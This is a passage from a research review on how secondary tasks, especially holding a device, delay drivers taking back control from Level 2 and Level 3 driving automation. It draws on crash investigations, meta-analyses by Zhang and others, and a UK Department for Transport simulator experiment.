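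The takeovers that matter most for safety are too rare to compare the effects of different tasks. In the owners' cars, Dunn and colleagues recorded 45 crashes and near-crashes with at least one automated function on, or one for every 61 hours of such driving. If drivers held something for a tenth of that time, and holding it made no difference, we would expect only four or five of these events while they were holding it. With so few events, a doubling of the risk would be hard to distinguish from chance.

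Drivers choose when to do secondary tasks, which distorts even these small numbers. Owners were doing one in 14 of the 45 events (31 per cent), compared with 46 to 58 per cent of ordinary clips with automation on. The share is probably lower because people put their phones away when traffic becomes difficult, which is also when near-crashes happen, not because secondary tasks prevent crashes. The pattern was reversed in the borrowed cars, where drivers were doing a task in 17 of 24 events.

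The Department for Transport cites a study by Kim and colleagues that attributed nearly 60 per cent of safety-critical events to misuse of Level 2 systems. Misuse included using a phone, but also driving in rain or fog and using the system on unsuitable roads, so the figure does not measure the risk from secondary tasks.

Crash investigators examine single cases in far more detail, but they too can struggle to tell what a driver's hands were doing. In 2018 a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver neither braked nor steered away. A game was active on the driver's phone, and the car had detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds. But investigators could not tell whether the driver was holding the phone, and the car's sensor,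 which measured turning force, could miss a lightly resting hand. The board concluded that the driver had probably been distracted by the game and had relied too much on Autopilot. The case is consistent with the experiments on silent steering failures, but it does not show how much the driver's failure to respond was due to where the eyes were and how much to where the hands were.

Fatal crashes have also happened with hands-free systems. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in total. When braking is enough to avoid a crash, noticing the stationary car in time probably matters more than where the driver's hands are.

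### Drivers' accounts of Level 3

Evidence from everyday use of Level 3 cars is much scarcer. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 systems, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work. The eight driving assessors in the team's hidden-driver study were not using a production car, but their comments are still useful because they described their thoughts aloud.

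The drivers received 88 takeover requests in just under ten hours, or about one every seven minutes. The experimenters triggered some of these at random, so a production car might issue them less often. Frequent requests would make it hard to get absorbed in a film or a long email. The experimenters suggest that when requests are frequent, staying alert may take less effort than repeatedly switching attention back to the road.

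The assessors wanted to know why the car had issued a takeover request. When they could see no reason, they searched the scene for one, and one of them wondered, "What am I doing wrong?" A driver who spends part of the time budget looking for a hazard that doesn't exist has less time to check the mirrors. A request that included the reason, such as the end of the permitted road or a sensor fault, could save that time.

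One assessor briefly checked a phone, but some recognised that they were unusually vigilant. One of them said, "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work," and attributed this to the habits of the job. Another said that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less often.

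## What reviews and pooled analyses show

An experiment with 30 drivers can easily miss a delay of a fifth of a second. Combining many experiments makes small delays easier to detect, but the experiments differ in their roads, time budgets and simulators, and these differences can be mistaken for effects of the secondary task. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants and analysed them in three ways to deal with this problem.

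### Three analyses of 129 studies

Within-study comparisons take two conditions from the same experiment, such as driving with and without a secondary task. The rest of the experiment stays the same, so the difference can show cause and effect. Between-study comparisons use all 520 averages, but they mix the effect of the task with everything else that varies between laboratories. A linear mixed-effects model combines the two approaches. It estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant, and allows for some studies having slower takeovers overall.

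The estimated effect of a takeover request depends on whether it is measured within or across experiments. Within experiments that compared takeovers with and without a request, the request made drivers faster. Across all the studies, however, takeovers took an average of 2.75 seconds with a request and 2.40 without one. This is probably because experiments with a request mostly simulated Level 3, where drivers tend to have more to put down and more time to do it.

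The results for secondary tasks were:

| Feature of the task | Average without it | Average with it | Added within experiments | Added in the mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the eyes | 2.49 s | 2.89 s | 0.29 s, hands-free tasks only | 0.20 s |
| Uses hearing or speech | 2.75 s | 2.67 s | – | No reliable effect |
| Loads working memory | 2.78 s | 2.60 s | – | No reliable effect |
| Hand operates something | 2.74 s | 2.72 s | – | No reliable effect |
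| Driver holds a device | 2.54 s | 3.61 s | 1.33 s | 0.56 s |

Holding a device had the largest effect in all three analyses, but the largest estimate was more than twice the smallest. The 1.33 seconds is a simple average of the differences between conditions, in which an experiment with 20 drivers counts as much as one with 100. Each such average comes from 4 to 17 studies. Zhang and colleagues also count drivers with no task as hands-free. If some of the experiments compared holding a device with having no task, the 1.33 seconds includes time lost to reading or typing as well as to holding the device.

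The raw gap of 1.07 seconds (2.54 versus 3.61) overstates the effect of handheld devices, because researchers tended to use them in less urgent takeovers with longer time budgets, where everyone is slower. The mixed model accounts for urgency, so its estimate of 0.56 seconds is better for an urgent takeover.

### From coefficients to seconds

The model predicts the natural logarithm of the average takeover time by adding a number for each feature of the situation. Take a Level 3 car that sounds a takeover request in an urgent scene, with no other traffic to consider, while the driver is looking at a mounted screen. The sum is

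ln(takeover time) = 1.0620 + 0.2850 − 0.2129 + 0.0975 − 0.4658 = 0.7658.

The first number is the starting value. The others stand for Level 3, an audible request, a visual task and high urgency, in that order. They add up to 0.7658, and the exponential of that sum gives a predicted takeover time of 2.15 seconds. Holding the device adds 0.2310, which raises the sum to 0.9968 and the predicted time to 2.71 seconds.

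Because the model adds effects to the logarithm of takeover time, each effect is a fixed percentage in any situation the model covers. Holding a device lengthens the takeover by 26 per cent, and a visual task lengthens it by 10 per cent. The reported test statistics imply uncertainty ranges of roughly 17 to 35 per cent for holding a device and 4 to 17 per cent for a visual task.

The same percentage of a longer time is more seconds:

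| Urgency | Eyes and hands free | Visual task, mounted | Visual task, held | Added by holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (collision within 8 s) | 1.95 s | 2.15 s | 2.71 s | 0.56 s |
| Medium (8 to 15 s) | 2.50 s | 2.75 s | 3.47 s | 0.72 s |
| Low (15 s or more, or no collision in prospect) | 3.11 s | 3.43 s | 4.32 s | 0.89 s |

In the bottom row, a driver reading from a handheld device takes 1.21 seconds longer to take back control than one whose eyes and hands are free. The within-study comparisons gave a similar difference of 1.33 seconds, so the two methods would agree if many of those experiments had compared a handheld device with no task in an unhurried takeover.

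The model explains much less about why one laboratory records slower takeovers than another. Nearly four fifths of the unexplained variation is between studies rather than between conditions of the same study. In a study one standard deviation slower than average, takeovers would take about 45 per cent longer under the same coded conditions, a bigger difference than holding a device makes. Zhang and colleagues could not code driving speed, the loudness of the request or the driver's fatigue, and suggest that these may account for some of the differences between studies.

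### Why holding costs more seconds when time is ample

The delay grows from 0.56 to 0.89 seconds because the model uses the logarithm of takeover time. Zhang and colleagues chose the logarithm because it fitted the spread of takeover times better, and they did not include a separate term for holding a device in a relaxed situation. They therefore assumed that the delay grows in proportion to takeover time and did not test this.

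The experiments compared in a 2019 review by Jarosch and colleagues provide better evidence for the pattern. Holding something delayed takeovers by amounts ranging from about 0.2 seconds when drivers had to brake to 1.5 seconds in non-critical traffic on real roads. Part of that difference may be because braking doesn't require free hands.

Zhang and colleagues explain why drivers use spare time by applying psychologist Heikki Summala's distinction, made for ordinary braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they are motivated to respond.

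Part of the pattern may also come from how researchers record takeovers. With a time budget of five seconds, they cannot record a takeover time of six seconds, because the car will already have crashed. Short budgets therefore exclude the slowest responses, in which a held object is likely to have interfered most, and this makes the average delay look smaller.

A smaller delay can still do more harm when the driver has less time. In the model, a driver with a five-second budget and a mounted screen has 2.85 seconds left after taking over, and holding the device instead takes away a fifth of that. With 15 seconds and low urgency, the driver has 11.57 seconds left, and holding the device takes away about a thirteenth. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend against handheld tasks wherever takeovers can be urgent, even though the delay in seconds is shortest in those situations.

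### Why operating a screen seems harmless

In this coding, "motoric" means operating a device, not holding it. This partly explains why holding a device delays a takeover while typing or tapping makes no difference.

People nearly always look at what they are operating. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.68 between visual and motoric tasks. Of the 513 averages coded for both, 309 involved a visual task and 224 a motoric one. Given these totals, a correlation of 0.68 means that about 220 of the 224 motoric tasks were also visual. That leaves about four averages from drivers who were operating something without needing to look at it, as in the experiment with a toy in a bag.

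The pooled data therefore cannot isolate the effect of a purely manual task, but comparing the 220 or so visual-manual conditions with about 90 that were only visual can show whether operating something adds to the effect of looking at it. It seems to add little. However, most of that comparison is between different studies, and motoric tasks were slightly more common in urgent scenes, where everyone responds faster. The model corrects for urgency using only three broad levels. Zhang and colleagues also removed features without a reliable effect from the final model, so they give no estimate or margin of error for motoric tasks, and a delay of, for example, 5 per cent cannot be ruled out.

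The absence of a cognitive effect calls for similar caution. Tasks that need working memory, such as the n-back, count as high cognitive load, and everything else, including having no task, counts as normal. The auditory category includes both films with sound and spoken questions. A phone call that requires thought could slow drivers in taking back control without the effect showing clearly in either category.

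### Other attempts to separate the features

Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, pooled only Level 3 experiments and asked questions drawn from the theory of task switching. They expressed each difference as *d*, the gap between two average takeover times divided by the standard deviation. If takeover times in an experiment have a standard deviation of one second, a *d* of 0.6 is a delay of 0.6 seconds. The ranges below follow from their test statistics:

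| Slower condition, compared with | Studies | *d* | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active task, monitoring | 12 | 0.663 | 0.22 to 1.11 |
| Something to put away, nothing to put away | 11 | 0.625 | 0.30 to 0.95 |
| Visual task, non-visual task | 9 | 0.326 | 0.04 to 0.61 |
| Thinking unlike driving, thinking like driving | 22 | 0.096 | 0.00 to 0.19 |

The order matches the one in the mixed model, with freeing the hands ranked above looking away. However, the ranges for these two features overlap widely, so the ranking is less certain than the averages suggest. Zhang and colleagues also used some of the same experiments, so the agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

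The last row tests the idea that drivers switch more easily from tasks that resemble driving. The effect is in the predicted direction but very small. Even if takeover times had a standard deviation of three seconds, it would be only 0.3 seconds. In the hidden-driver experiment on a test track, people took over about 1.1 seconds sooner after Tetris than after tasks on a laptop. The pooled result makes it more likely that putting away the laptop caused much of that difference.

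*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a later meta-analysis of 42 papers, seems to contradict the finding that motor operation adds nothing to takeover time. It classifies tasks as visual, auditory, motoric and mental. Tasks that were visual and mental lengthened takeovers, and tasks that were also motoric lengthened them more. But a "motoric" task could be one on a handheld phone or one on a mounted screen. If many of the motoric tasks involved handheld devices, the extra delay is the one that Zhang and colleagues attribute to holding a device. Most of the other factors that the researchers tested to explain why results varied had no reliable effect.

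### Reviews that rank tasks differently

Jarosch and colleagues considered the experiments too different to combine, so they compared results one by one instead of calculating an average effect. They concluded that effects are large enough to matter in practice only when the driver's state is severely mismatched to the demands of the takeover, for example when the driver cannot perceive the request, has turned away from the wheel or is holding something. They found that the effects of visual and mental load were less consistent, and that looking away seemed to affect the quality of takeovers more than their timing.

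Their conclusion fits the pooled results well, and they cite an early version of the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covered 93 studies, to show this. But both groups drew on many of the same experiments. Several of the reviewers, who mostly worked for carmakers and their suppliers, had run some of those experiments themselves. They therefore knew the methods in detail, but their review is not an independent check on the research.

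In *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 143 papers from 2016 to 2024 and put the tasks in almost the opposite order. They concluded that phone calls, answering questions, the 2-back and SuRT lengthen takeovers more than watching a video, reading or resting with closed eyes. They reason that the first group demands more of the senses and memory, and often requires a response.

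This ranking is based on how complex the tasks are, not on pooled measurements. In one respect it conflicts with measurements. Zhang and colleagues found that closing the eyes beforehand delayed takeovers by 1.19 seconds compared with staying alert without a task, although this estimate comes from five or fewer studies. SuRT requires the eyes and a finger as well as thought, so its place near the top does not show that thinking matters more than looking.

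Some evidence suggests that a conversation can be worse than a film. Liang and colleagues list results from a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, in which drivers on the phone took back control 0.09 to 0.31 seconds later than drivers watching a video. Drivers on the phone were slower with all seven combinations of sound, light and vibration used to request a takeover. But the standard deviations were around one second, and all seven comparisons came from the same experiment, so they are not independent.

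The reviewers also disagree because they had different questions. Wu and colleagues want to predict a particular driver's takeover time, which depends on how absorbed the driver is in the task and how familiar it is, as well as on the type of task. They note that the same magazine or book can produce different delays depending on how engaged the reader is, and that a complex task may become easy for someone who does it often. Averages by type of task don't show either effect.

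The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues identifies 23 factors that influence takeover time from 100 articles, including fatigue, trust, traffic and the type of request, but does not try to settle the ranking. Many of these factors affect one another, so it is hard to isolate any single one by comparing studies. For example, a driver's age may affect which task they choose, how absorbed they become and how cautiously they respond.

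### A government experiment with everyday objects

The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports a new experiment, not a pooled analysis, but it is sometimes useful alongside these reviews because it covers a wide range of everyday tasks. "User in charge" is the British legal term for the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car. A research agency ran the experiment in simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University, and analysed data from 87 people, 63 at UCL.

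Each participant took back control eight times on a simulated motorway, each time after two to four minutes of automated driving. The car was either approaching roadworks at 68 mph or leaving a traffic jam at 37 mph. Participants had up to 30 seconds to take over and were told to do so as soon as they felt ready and safe. They were not told what to do with the objects they were using. Researchers used video to judge whether participants had fully stopped the task and put the objects away.

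| Task | Takeover time, UCL | Takeover time, Loughborough | Fully stopped, UCL | Fully stopped, Loughborough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, traffic jam | 3.08 s | 3.24 s | – | – |
| None, roadworks | 3.12 s | 3.58 s | – | – |
| Drinking water | 3.11 s | 3.87 s | 88% | 88% |
| "Eating" cotton balls | 4.02 s | 4.59 s | 81% | 79% |
| Film on a mounted phone | 4.28 s | 4.57 s | 16% | 44% |
| Magazine | 4.33 s | 4.50 s | 90% | 96% |
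| Word search or sudoku | 4.43 s | 4.67 s | 80% | 83% |
| Tetris on a handheld phone | 4.58 s | 5.25 s | 12% | 83% |

At both sites, drivers took longest to take back control when they had been playing the handheld game, as the meta-analyses would predict. But the magazine, which drivers also had to put down, delayed them no more than a film on a mounted phone. One reason may be that magazine readers often glanced up at the road, while some film watchers had slumped across the seat. The difference in delay between held and mounted objects may disappear when the tasks also differ in how absorbing they are.

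At UCL, participants simulated eating popcorn by dropping cotton balls into a cup strapped under their chin, one of the few measured tasks that occupy the hands but demand little from the eyes. It delayed takeovers by about 0.9 seconds compared with doing nothing, though some of the delay may come from the unfamiliar equipment. Drinking water caused almost no delay, probably because most people were not holding the cup when the request came. The result is therefore weak evidence of how long it takes to find a cup holder with a full cup in hand.

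At UCL, 88 per cent of people playing Tetris had not fully stopped when they took over. Many put the phone on the passenger seat with the game still running, and glanced back at it or tried to turn it off while driving. A takeover time of 4.58 seconds therefore does not mean the task was over by then. At Loughborough, most people stopped fully and took longer, but they also had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to hand over control, so the two sites are not directly comparable.

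The experiment was less successful at measuring the quality of takeovers. No task had a reliable effect on lane keeping, but an effect would have been hard to detect because more than half of the UCL drivers with no task strayed from their lane in the roadworks scene. Some participants found the simulator's steering too light or too stiff. Drivers at both sites spent only about half a second looking in their mirrors between the takeover request and the end of 30 seconds of manual driving.

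### What averages leave out

Experiments with similar takeover times can have very different crash rates. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, sorted 150 average takeover times from 36 simulator papers into four groups of similar experiments. One group had an average takeover time of 2.54 seconds and a crash rate of 15.4 per cent, while another had an average of 2.64 seconds and a crash rate of 1.7 per cent. Secondary tasks were more often compulsory in the group with the higher crash rate.

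This does not show that the tasks caused the extra crashes, because the groups also differed in their simulators and time budgets, and Soares and colleagues formed the groups partly by journal rank. The crash rates come from only ten averages in one group and eight in the other. Only 8 of the 36 papers reported crash data, and four of those recorded no crashes, which is why pooled analyses have concentrated on time.

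Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In the Department for Transport experiment, takeover times ranged from 0.70 to 24.4 seconds, and the longest was by someone reading a magazine. At UCL, magazine readers had a mean of 4.33 seconds and a standard deviation of 3.39. Their times had a long tail on the slow side, since a symmetrical bell curve with that mean and standard deviation would put about a tenth of the takeovers before the request. The experiment also excluded people who wear glasses, so it included no one who has to swap reading glasses for driving glasses before taking over.

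Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82. A task that slows the average driver is therefore likely to slow the slowest drivers by more. If holding a device lengthened everyone's takeover by 26 per cent, a driver who would have needed 6 seconds would need 7.6, which is too long for a seven-second budget. The effect on slow drivers could be larger, because in the 2017 tablet experiment a minority who put the tablet away before taking over accounted for much of the delay.

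To allow for such drivers, Liang and colleagues propose that cars set the time budget by predicting the driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. They subtracted average takeover times from the budgets recommended in earlier experiments and got an average buffer of 6 seconds, on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But in most of those experiments, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, so the results don't show whether a longer one would have been better.

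Drivers who never respond distort the averages most, because they have no takeover time to include. Suppose eight out of ten drivers take over after 2 seconds and two after 6 seconds, for an average of 2.8 seconds. With a harder task, the first eight take 2.3 seconds and the other two never respond. The average falls to 2.3 seconds, so the harder task appears to speed drivers up by half a second, although two have crashed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out such drivers makes takeovers look faster, and they warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or set a safe time budget.

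Missed responses are most likely when the car gives no warning, but only 34 of the 520 averages came from takeovers without a request, and only 62 from Level 2 automation. The 26 per cent penalty for holding a device therefore applies mainly to drivers using Level 3 automation who have just heard an alarm.
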